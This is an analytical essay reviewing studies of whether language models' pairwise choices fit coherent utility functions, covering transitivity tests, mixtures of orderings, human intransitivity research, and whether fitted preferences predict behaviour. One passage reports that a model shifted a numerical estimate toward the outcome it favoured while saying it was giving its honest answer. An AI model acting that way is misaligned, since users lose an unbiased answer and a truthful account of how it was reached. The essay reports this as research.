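A model can be decisive without being consistent, because it can be firm about every choice in a cycle. These results therefore don't show that the training created new conflicts. The researchers followed the same models and changed the fit by training them, but a change in fit alone doesn't show who or what caused it.

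### Three explanations of the trend

Utility functions might fit the choices of more capable models better because training made those models more consistent, because they answer less noisily, or because they resolved conflicts among their own preferences. These explanations could all be partly true, and each would make the fit improve with capability.

Training is the explanation with the most direct support. Developers train stronger models on more text and usually work harder to make them reliable assistants. Either could make a model's choices consistent without the model ever detecting a conflict between its preferences. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), for example, supervised training reduced decision errors in every model. Mazeika and colleagues also used training to move a model's choices toward those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

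They also found that the fitted utilities of more capable models are more alike, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. The coherence argument doesn't favor any particular way of resolving conflicts between preferences, so if each model had resolved its own conflicts independently, we would expect their utilities to differ, unless the models started with similar values and similar ways of settling conflicts. But the similarity would also increase if the models had shared preferences all along and only became less noisy in expressing them.

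An example shows how much a reduction in noise can do. Take the earlier agent whose tendencies contain no cycle, and suppose the gaps between its Bradley–Terry scores become ten times as large:

| | Original agent | Gaps ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 57% | 94% |
| B over C | 57% | 94% |
| A over C | 63% | Over 99% |
| Cycles in one round of choices | 24% | 0.8% |
| Held-out accuracy | 59% | 96% |

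Cycles almost disappear and accuracy rises by 37 points, but the ranking is the same and the agent had no conflict to resolve. An analyst who saw only the last two rows might think the agent had made its preferences consistent.

Asking each question 20 times, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes only some of this noise. If a model chooses A over B 57% of the time, it will still choose B more often than A in about 20% of sets of 20 answers. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in raw choices and used a setting that lets answers vary, so noise probably affects their cycle rates more.

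But noise can't fully explain the inconsistency that remains. Chawla and colleagues found that models' choices still violated transitivity when they held the prompt and the order of the options fixed. The noise explanation also overlaps with the training one, because training may make the answers steadier.

The forecast about advanced AI depends on the third explanation, but the two studies are poorly suited to test it. Each question presents only two options, so a model could notice a cycle only by recalling its other choices or working out what it would choose in comparisons the question doesn't mention. In the 2025 study, models also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through a conflict in writing. The reasoning models in the 2026 study could think before they answered, but each question still gave them only one pair.

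If the models resolved their own conflicts, they probably did so during training. A model might, for instance, reason about competing aims while practicing a task, and training might then reinforce whatever compromise it reached. Neither study examined the models during training, so this remains possible. Testing it would require finding a conflict in one model, letting the model respond to it, and then asking the same questions again.

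## Whether the leftover inconsistency is noise or several orderings

Some of an agent's choices will usually contradict any ordering an analyst fits to them. The analyst can treat these choices as noise, meaning random departures from a single ordering. But the agent may instead be switching at random between several consistent orderings, using each with a fixed probability.

Such a mixture can produce a cycle. Suppose that before each choice between two of the three cars, the agent picks speed, safety or beauty with equal probability and takes the car that scores higher on it. From best to worst, the cars rank A, B, C on speed; B, C, A on safety; and C, A, B on beauty. The agent therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, which suggests indifference, but the agent is never indifferent, because no two cars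 score the same on any feature.

Condorcet described the same paradox for majority votes in 1785. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober apply it to a single person. In their example, a doctoral student repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. The student doubts her rationality until she explains that she teaches in a different building on each of their three meeting days and always picks the nearer place.

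Another student's advisor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time. These shares contain no majority cycle, yet no mixture of strict orderings could produce them. A strict ordering agrees with at most two of the three choices, so in any mixture the shares add up to at most 200%, and here they add up to 210%. Regenwetter and colleagues use an equivalent condition called the triangle inequality.

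The original car-chooser's shares of 80, 80 and 60% add up to 220%, so it doesn't follow a mixture of orderings either. The feature it tends to notice depends on which pair of cars it is comparing, so its chance of using each ranking also varies by pair. An analyst who rules out noise therefore still can't assume the agent has several orderings with fixed weights.

### A motive that decides one choice in twenty

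A mixture of orderings can also look like a single ordering with a few mistakes. Suppose an agent choosing among three jobs ranks them A, B, C by salary 95% of the time and C, B, A by free time the other 5%. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C 95% of the time each.

The Bradley–Terry model ranks the options A, B, C. It predicts that the agent will choose A over B 91% of the time, B over C 91% of the time, and A over C 99% of the time. Its held-out accuracy is 95%, the highest any prediction could reach. The analyst counts every choice based on free time as an error.

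An agent that cares only about salary but presses the wrong button one time in twenty would produce the same three percentages. This agent has no conflict to resolve, whereas the first agent has two motives that favor different jobs in every pair.

Even an analyst who knew about both motives couldn't tell from the percentages what the first agent would do on reflection. It might dismiss its free-time choices as lapses, keep them as reasonable exceptions, or combine salary and free time into one score. How often the agent acts on a motive doesn't show how much that motive matters to it. The 5% might be the days when the agent's child is ill, and the agent might trust its judgment most on those days. If job B pays nearly as well as A and leaves nearly as much free time as C, a combined score could put B first, although neither of the agent's current rankings does.

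If the child were ill less often and free time decided only one choice in a hundred, accuracy would rise to 99%, but the two motives would still conflict.

Looking at several choices together can sometimes help distinguish noise from several orderings. An agent that switches between rankings, but keeps the same one for a whole round of three choices, reverses all three in 5% of rounds. An agent that presses the wrong button independently each time does so in one round out of 8,000. But if the first agent picks a ranking separately for each choice, both agents produce the same patterns.

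### Testing language models for noise around one ordering

In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around a single ordering could explain the inconsistent choices of seven open-weight language models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In a fourth task, taken from the Moral Machine, an experiment on people, it chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice.

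Each task had 50 items, which makes 1,225 pairs. The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, with four versions of the prompt and both orders of the options, and labeled the options with random letters.

Their test checks for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. The car-chooser falls 40 percentage points short, because it chooses A over C 40% of the time and would have to do so at least 80% of the time. But the test can miss a mixture of orderings, as it does with the job-chooser, which passes because all three of its shares are 95%.

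Small shortfalls also arise by chance when an analyst estimates percentages from a limited number of answers. Chawla and colleagues therefore calculated the average shortfall over all sets of three items and compared it with simulations of a noisy chooser that has one ordering. In the simulations, the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between their average win rates, and a wider gap never lowers it.

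In nearly every case, the models' average shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations. The researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, and the excess was still significant every time. Differences in wording or position between questions therefore can't fully explain it.

In the controlled tests, the excess was typically 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess as small as Qwen's hardly matters in practice, and it might be an artifact of the simulation method. The simulations give two pairs of cities the same probability if the gap in win rates is the same, but a chooser with one ordering could be certain that New York is larger than Los Angeles and unsure about two mid-sized cities with the same gap. Chawla and colleagues justify the method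 as an approximation that works when the items' scores are close together.

### Which violations count against a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. In these models, the agent draws a utility for each option and chooses the option with the higher utility. Their claim is true if the noise has the same distribution for every option, as in Bradley–Terry, but not if some options have noisier utilities than others.

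Suppose a Thurstonian model has means of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. A beats B almost every time, but C's utility varies so much that A beats C only 58% of the time and B beats C 54% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C almost every time. The model violates this requirement by about 42 percentage points, although its means form a single ordering.

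Failure on the 2026 test is evidence against Bradley–Terry and other models that assume equal noise. It doesn't show that the Thurstonian model in the 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues is wrong, because that model gives each outcome its own variance.

That model must still satisfy a weaker condition called moderate transitivity. Roughly, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the lower of those two rates. The example satisfies this, since A beats C 58% of the time and the lower of the other two rates is 54%. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) prove that moderate transitivity is the only testable implication of a whole class of models, those in which choices depend on the difference between two options' utilities divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are. The class includes Thurstonian models with unequal variances and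 versions in which the utilities of different options rise and fall together.

The following cases show what each kind of violation rules out. In each, the agent chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time.

| A over C | What the choices violate | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Strong stochastic transitivity | One ordering with equal noise, such as Bradley–Terry |
| 55% | Moderate transitivity as well | Thurstonian models with unequal variances as well |
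| 40% | Majority choices form a cycle | Any model in which the higher-ranked option usually wins |

A mixture of orderings could produce all three cases. Even a cycle in the majority choices doesn't completely rule out a single ordering. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, point out that lopsided errors could cause the cycle. For example, an agent might slightly prefer A to C but choose C more than half the time because it misjudges that pair.

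The average shortfall in the 2026 study combines all three kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how many are majority cycles, but at least one is. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No choice of variances in a Thurstonian model could reproduce that pattern.

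### Fitting several orderings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings to the same choices. For each choice, their model picks ordering k with probability π(k). It then tosses a fair coin with probability α(k), and otherwise applies the Bradley–Terry formula to that ordering's scores:

P(A over B) = sum over k of π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × f(u(k, A) − u(k, B)) ]

where f(x) is again 1/(1 + e^−x). The coin toss allows for hard dilemmas in which a language model says it is picking at random. With five orderings of 50 items, the researchers had about 250 adjustable numbers to fit 1,225 percentages.

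They summarize the weights by an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)). This is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 3 if three orderings share it equally. For the job-chooser with its 95 and 5% weights, it is 1.2. The estimates for the language models, rounded to one decimal place, were:

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
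| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

An asterisk marks a fit with poor convergence, meaning the sampling procedure did not settle reliably on an answer. Estimates near 5 also need caution, because five was the maximum. In trials on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

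One ordering was enough in eight of the 28 cases. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering on the Moral Machine, which ranked saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The older and smaller Gemma 3 12B had about two orderings there, and neither was easy to interpret. On jokes, however, Gemma 4 had about three orderings and Gemma 3 only one, so the results don't fit a simple trend toward coherence in newer models.

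The number of orderings also explains less about the violations than one might expect. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest excess shortfalls, 7.7 points, but the mixture method found only one ordering. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge of half-lives collapse onto a single uninformative ranking. But any single ranking with equal noise, even an uninformative one, would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so something else must cause OLMo's violations. One possible cause is a tendency that depends on the pair, like the car-chooser's. The mixtures of orderings that the method fits must obey the triangle inequality, even with the coin tosses, so they couldn't reproduce the car-chooser's percentages.

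### Whether the extra orderings predict anything

More adjustable numbers always allow a closer fit to the choices used in fitting. To guard against this, Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest, and measured their squared error in predicting the hidden percentages. In most cases, the mixture predicted as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with or without the coin toss. This is good evidence that the inconsistencies in the choices contain patterns that Bradley–Terry misses.

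The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Yet the mixture method found more than one ordering for five of the seven models on jokes and for four on city populations. A fit can therefore contain several orderings even when the additional ones add little to its predictions.

The comparison also left out a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, which has fewer parameters than the five-part mixture and would be compatible with some of the same violations. Fitting both models to the same choices would show how much of the gain requires several orderings and how much comes from letting some items be noisier than others.

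Even when several orderings improve the predictions, they do not necessarily represent different sets of values. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. On the population task, DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering ranked it 41st among the 50 cities, while two other orderings, with weights of 29% and 12%, ranked it third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. Correcting such an error would improve the model's factual knowledge rather than resolve a conflict between its preferences.

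For moral choices, they propose that language models contain a "parliament of thoughts", because their training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values. For comparison, they fitted the mixture to people's answers from the Moral Machine. The largest ordering, with 59% of the weight, protected vulnerable people, while another, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and others of high status. These answers came from many people, so the different orderings may belong to different people. Each of the other records came from a single language model, so differences between respondents can't explain the orderings found in it.

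Chawla and colleagues do not claim to have found a mechanism behind the orderings, and no evidence beyond the choices yet confirms that the orderings correspond to anything in the models. They suggest looking for the orderings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. They fitted the mixtures to answers pooled over all four prompts and both orders. Some prompts for the joke task told the model it was a comedian, so one of its orderings could partly be the ranking it follows when playing that role.

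The distinction between noise and several orderings is also blurry. When a Thurstonian agent draws a utility for every option, the draws form a ranking, so even ordinary noise amounts to a mixture of many rankings. Related options suggest a second set of values when they move together, for example if one child rises in the ranking and the other children rise too. But noise that affects all the children at once would look the same, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this noise from a second set of values.

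### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over this question since Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) reported an experiment designed to produce cycles. The first of five gambles offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. The students saw the prize in dollars but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore small differences in the chance and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. Anyone who follows that rule prefers each gamble to the next, but prefers the last to the first.

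Of 18 Harvard students, eight showed signs of this pattern in a first session and went on to the main experiment, where they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight produced majority cycles. The first student chose each gamble over the next at least 75% of the time, but the first gamble over the last only 15%. One student described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterward, but doubted that it could lead to inconsistency. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

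Regenwetter and colleagues replied that a majority cycle can come from someone who is consistent at every moment but changes rankings over time, like the advisor. They therefore tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality. Six of the eight students violated it, but only one violation was statistically significant. The first student, for example, chose the first gamble over the third 70% of the time, the third over the last 60%, and the last over the first 85%. These add up to 215%, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 200% but could be due to chance with 20 choices per pair.

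For three options, the triangle inequality is a stricter test than the rule against majority cycles, allowing two-thirds of all possible combinations of percentages rather than three-quarters. In a new experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 18 unscreened students on three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting records violated the inequality significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce, and both came from the same student. They concluded that there is little evidence that people have intransitive preferences.

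Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for intransitivity was weak but objected to the method. Two people can have nearly identical percentages even if one is always consistent and the other never is. In his example, each person chooses once from every pair in each of 100 rounds:

| Choices in a round | Rounds for the first person | Rounds for the second person |
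|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |

Both people choose A over B, B over C and C over A about two-thirds of the time each, and both satisfy the triangle inequality. But the second person's choices form a cycle in every round. Satisfying the inequality therefore shows only that a mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the percentages.

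Birnbaum recommends analyzing each round of answers as a whole and asking each question twice per round. If a person's preferences stay fixed within a round and their two answers to a question differ, one of them must be an error. For instance, if the answers differ in 18% of rounds, the implied error rate is 10%, because the chance that exactly one of the two answers is an error is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The analyst can then account for errors and estimate how often the person's underlying preferences form each ranking or cycle.

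The method of Regenwetter and colleagues assumes instead that a person's choices are independent and that their probabilities stay the same throughout the experiment. Birnbaum found signs of drift in their data. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds closer together in time were more alike. *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013), a rebuttal to his later work on the question, argued that his tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates and gave results that didn't replicate within the same person.

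More recently, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times as evidence. People tend to answer slowly, and make the most errors, when two options are close in value. If errors caused most cycles, the cycles should usually include a slow choice. But in two earlier experiments that they reanalyzed, 54% and 90% of the violations of majority transitivity consisted entirely of fast choices. With a stricter version of this method, they concluded that some people's preferences are intransitive, and that neither noise nor a changing set of consistent rankings can explain all the cycles. In the most common pattern, which resembles Tversky's, a person accepts a series of small trade-offs one at a time and then undoes them in a single large one.

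The language-model studies from 2025 and 2026 fitted utility models to percentages for each pair, so Birnbaum's objection applies to them too. Each question was also a separate prompt about one pair, so a model could use a different ranking for each question, and the answers don't form natural rounds. A researcher could create rounds by asking about all three pairs in one conversation. But the model could then read its earlier answers, so consistency might show only that it had matched its later answers to the earlier ones.

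## Whether the fitted ordering predicts other choices and behavior

A fitted ordering is usually judged by how accurately it predicts held-out choices. But these choices come from the same questionnaire, with the same outcomes, wording and answer format, and only the pairings are new. Any consistent pattern in how a model answers the questionnaire will therefore improve the prediction, whether or not the pattern has to do with the outcomes. For example, if a person always takes the top file from an alphabetically ordered stack, an alphabetical ranking fitted to their choices would predict the held-out ones perfectly.

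Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports an average accuracy of 94.4%, but the questionnaire can make choices much easier to predict. A typical fit used about 9,100 questions about some 150 outcomes, so each outcome had already appeared in more than a hundred questions. Many pairs were also easy because some outcomes differed mainly in how many people or animals survived, and the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with that number. Simply guessing that a model would rather save 1,000 people than one would get many pairs right. Accuracy averaged 98.6% for outcomes about saving members of different religions, and 92.1% for political policies, which have no such number.

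A harder test has to change the wording, the options or what the model is doing.

### The same lives in different words

Mazeika and colleagues used fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked the model to compare different numbers of people from different countries, saved from terminal illness, and then fitted a curve for each country:

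u = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people saved. A number of lives in one country is equivalent to a number in another if the two countries' curves give them the same utility. If both countries have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, one life in the favored country is worth e^2.3, or about ten, in the other. Halving that difference would cut this exchange rate to about three. So a moderate change in the utilities can greatly change the exchange rate without changing the ranking of the countries.

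In each question, the model had to say which "implied state of the world" it preferred. One option might be that 600 Christians are saved, and the other that 500 Muslims are, but neither specified what happened to the other group. In an online discussion of the study, a critic who had rerun some of the experiments argued that models may treat the options as two pieces of news. The value of news depends on what else it implies. If you hear that an American has recovered from malaria, for example, you may worry about an outbreak in the United States.

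The critic therefore rewrote the options to state what happens to both groups, so the models chose between 600 Christians living while 500 Muslims die and 500 Muslims living while 600 Christians die. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, although the exchange rates between lives still weren't exactly one to one. The critic concluded that the order of some preferences might stay the same when the framing changes, but that their numerical magnitudes do not.

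Mazeika, the study's first author, replied that the researchers intended the model to judge each outcome against an assumed baseline. Terminal illness exists everywhere, so on this view news of a rescue has no further implications. Mazeika agreed that they should have been clearer about whether one outcome excludes the other, but wouldn't expect a question that specifies this to produce identical utilities, because it describes different states of the world. Mazeika also reported that the utilities hardly changed when the question added that the people "would otherwise die", and that they were stable across paraphrases and during long software tasks as long as the model kept its default persona.

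Stability across paraphrases addresses only part of the criticism. If every paraphrase leaves open what happens to the other group, a model could misunderstand them all in the same way and still give stable answers. People who read that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life probably imagine that it can save only one group. The critic's wording is closer to that situation, and it shrank the rates.

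Mazeika added that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one. Mazeika also accepted that the models don't have a single utility function. Reasoning may have corrected a bias, or it may just have led the models to read the question more carefully.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wants in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, then asked different types of question about that person's preferences. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also showed the models two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

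The answers to the two questions should be consistent. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $340 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $280. The first flight is then worth $100 more than its price and the second $60 more, so the second ticket would have to be $40 cheaper to be as good a deal. If the model's direct estimate of that discount is $90, no fixed values for the two flights can reproduce all three estimates.

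Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to reduce noise and still found large disagreements, especially between the two types of question. Their test is more demanding than most because the dollar amounts have to match, not just the order. It also concerns the preferences a model attributes to someone else. But it shows that a utility function could fit either type of answer well and still predict the other type incorrectly.

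### Making an option better

If you prefer a job to a vacation, you should normally still prefer the job if it paid more. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar built a test on this idea in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took outcomes from the 2025 study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder from worst to best. A ladder about a recession, for instance, might run from a deep slump to a barely noticeable slowdown. After human reviewers corrected the ladders and another model checked the order of the steps, 100 of the 146 remained.

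Each tested model compared all seven steps of a ladder with 30 fixed statements from outside it. The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, as in the 2025 study. For every ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the steps improve:

p(1) ≤ p(2) ≤ … ≤ p(7)

The score is the share of curves that pass, which Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge is a strict measure. A curve of 10, 25, 40, 60, 55, 80 and 95% fails, although the model would have passed if it had chosen the fifth step one more time in 20. A model that answered by coin toss would pass less than 1% of the time.

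A failure also doesn't always mean that the model's usual choices form a cycle. When the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so the choices form a cycle if the fourth step usually beats a statement and the fifth usually loses to it. If the win rate against the statement only dips from 60% to 55%, there is no cycle, because both steps still usually win.

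For the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning both off and on, the results were:

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on | Curves with a significant trend, off | Curves with a significant trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
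| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Larger models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This does not match the trend in the original scaling experiment, although half of the models in the table come from one family.

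Reasoning raised the score of five models, and Nano with reasoning beat the full GPT-5.4 without it. The last two columns make it risky to draw conclusions about coherence from these scores, because a flat curve also passes. A model that would always choose saving lives over a personal windfall, however large, is coherent and produces a flat curve, but its choices don't show whether it can keep the steps in order. With reasoning on, Opus passed on 80.1% of its curves, but only 58.0% had a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. The share with a trend fell in all six models when they reasoned, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves rather than better-ordered ones.

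Ajayi and colleagues also show that a fitted model can predict choices well even when those choices often reverse. They fitted a simple model to 80% of the pairs, using only the step number and the statement on the other side. They then compared held-out answers in which the language model chose the ladder's outcome with those in which it chose the statement. On average, the simple model gave the ladder's outcome a higher predicted probability in the former about 92% of the time. This fell to 66% when the researchers shuffled the step numbers, so the language models were clearly responding to the steps. Yet only 59.5% of curves passed across all the language models and settings.

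They doubt that noise explains the failures, because the failures cluster by topic. With reasoning on, an average of 89% of curves passed for ladders about life and species, but only 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but the final set has only three ladders about personal freedom and one about religion, so a few awkwardly written steps could explain much of the difference.

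### Offering the model what it prefers

A model doesn't have to do any work for the outcomes it chooses in a questionnaire, so Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder when those outcomes were at stake. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won.

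For each comparison, the researchers took one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. Three other models judged which text was better, without knowing what the sponsor had promised. To check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice, the researchers also varied the prompt in other ways:

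| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked reward against low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Direct request for effort against no request | 76.8% |
| Harmful reward against no reward | 40.5% |

The preferred rewards won 51.2% of the time, about as often as chance would predict (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6%). A small effect is still possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking for good work. The figures leave out ties, which the judges declared in more than half of the 8,400 pairs. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the 51.2% to about 50.6%.

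Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several easy explanations for why preferred rewards didn't improve the models' essays over a baseline. Asking for effort did improve the essays over that baseline, so the models had room to write better. A larger gap between the two rewards' utilities did not reliably produce more wins, and letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

Other explanations remain. In three of the four sets of outcomes, the low-ranked reward was also a rescue, but of fewer people or a less popular animal, so a writer might gladly do their best for either reward. The promise that a sponsor would pay to save 60 giraffes because of an essay may also be too implausible to influence a model, whereas a request for effort works whether or not the sponsor is believable. Finally, the essay prompt ended with an instruction to focus solely on the topic, which a model could interpret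 as an instruction to ignore the reward.

The results with harmful rewards suggest that models did not ignore the promised consequences altogether. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and the texts got worse even after the researchers removed refusals. This may be a trained reaction to harmful requests rather than a sign that the models gave these outcomes very low utility. Still, a promised consequence could affect the writing, but whether it ranked high or low had no detectable effect.

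### Where preferences do carry over

A model's preferences seem to predict which answer it gives better than how well it performs a task. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals were both in line with their preferences. The effects on task performance were mixed or absent, much as in the incentive experiment.

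Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that models' preferences affected their answers even when users wanted an unbiased one. In one test, they asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one example, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, kept revising its assumptions while saying that it was giving its honest answer, and stopped at 36 million.

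The giraffe test infers the model's values from the same behavior they are supposed to explain. Betley and colleagues avoid this problem in another test. They first asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, and then, in a separate conversation, asked them to pick at random between two activities for an undecided user. GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models picked the activities they had rated higher more often. Their stated preferences predicted their choices even though the choices were supposed to be random.

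In an exploratory experiment, they also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. This result comes closest to contradicting Zhou and Ackerman's. One difference is that the transfer itself brought about the outcome, whereas an essay would do so only if it won a competition.

Free behavior can also predict choices. Wang and colleagues let 20 models write about anything they liked, then constructed questions that would call for similar texts. When the models later chose which questions to answer, nearly all preferred the constructed questions to every category of real questions from Quora. But the models also preferred well-written questions, and the constructed ones may have been better written than those from Quora.

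### Generous answers and selfish games

A questionnaire may also miss how a model trades off one aim against another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 tests, some standard and some new, of how much weight they give to equality, the environment and other people's earnings. The models then played three games with a scripted partner, whose strategy was described in the prompt.

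In one game, each player receives ten tokens per round and can contribute some of them to a common project. If a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, a player who cares only about its own earnings keeps the token, since 1 is more than 0.6, while a player who cares equally about both players' earnings contributes it, since 0.6 + 0.8 is more than 1.

In the tests, all three models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own, but in the games, the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero. The models also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the tests. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because the gap persisted in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for. The estimates also allowed for random choices and other departures from perfect maximization.

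But the models did not behave arbitrarily in the games. Abels and colleagues fitted a model of preferences and decision habits to choices in one game and used it, without refitting, to predict choices in another. Its predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that was given the values the language model had been told to hold and assumed perfect play. So a utility function can predict behavior in new situations if the analyst fits it to similar behavior.

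To test the predictions, the researchers instructed the language models to adopt particular priorities, such as protecting the environment, and gave the same instructions in both games. The models may have behaved similarly in the two games partly because they were following the same instructions, so the similarity doesn't show that a model without instructions has one stable set of preferences. Each game also had only one description, and different wording might have changed the results here too.

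How closely two sets of answers agree can depend on which answers the analyst allows. In *Mind the Gap*, models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in abstract comparisons and again through their choices in detailed dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it had to choose every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions, because that ranking then used only the comparisons in which it chose one value over the other. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made few decisive choices.

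The match was closer for more capable models when neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract comparisons, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. There was no such trend when every comparison required a choice. Capable models may have firm preferences that carry over from principles to cases, but the trend comes from a small sample and depends on the protocol.

Models making medical decisions show a similar gap between acting consistently and describing their aims. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of different diagnoses and for a decision, then estimated how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for those decisions to be reasonable. Many models' decisions were fairly coherent by this standard, but the models had significant trouble reporting the objectives their decisions implied,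 and also had trouble adopting objectives a user gave them.

### What a failed incentive rules out

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the questionnaires don't detect "desires" that motivate models the way equivalent preferences motivate animals. Their experiment supports this for one kind of motivation, extra effort on a writing task. It is evidence that the models have no preferences among the outcomes only to the extent that preferring an outcome would make a model work harder for it.

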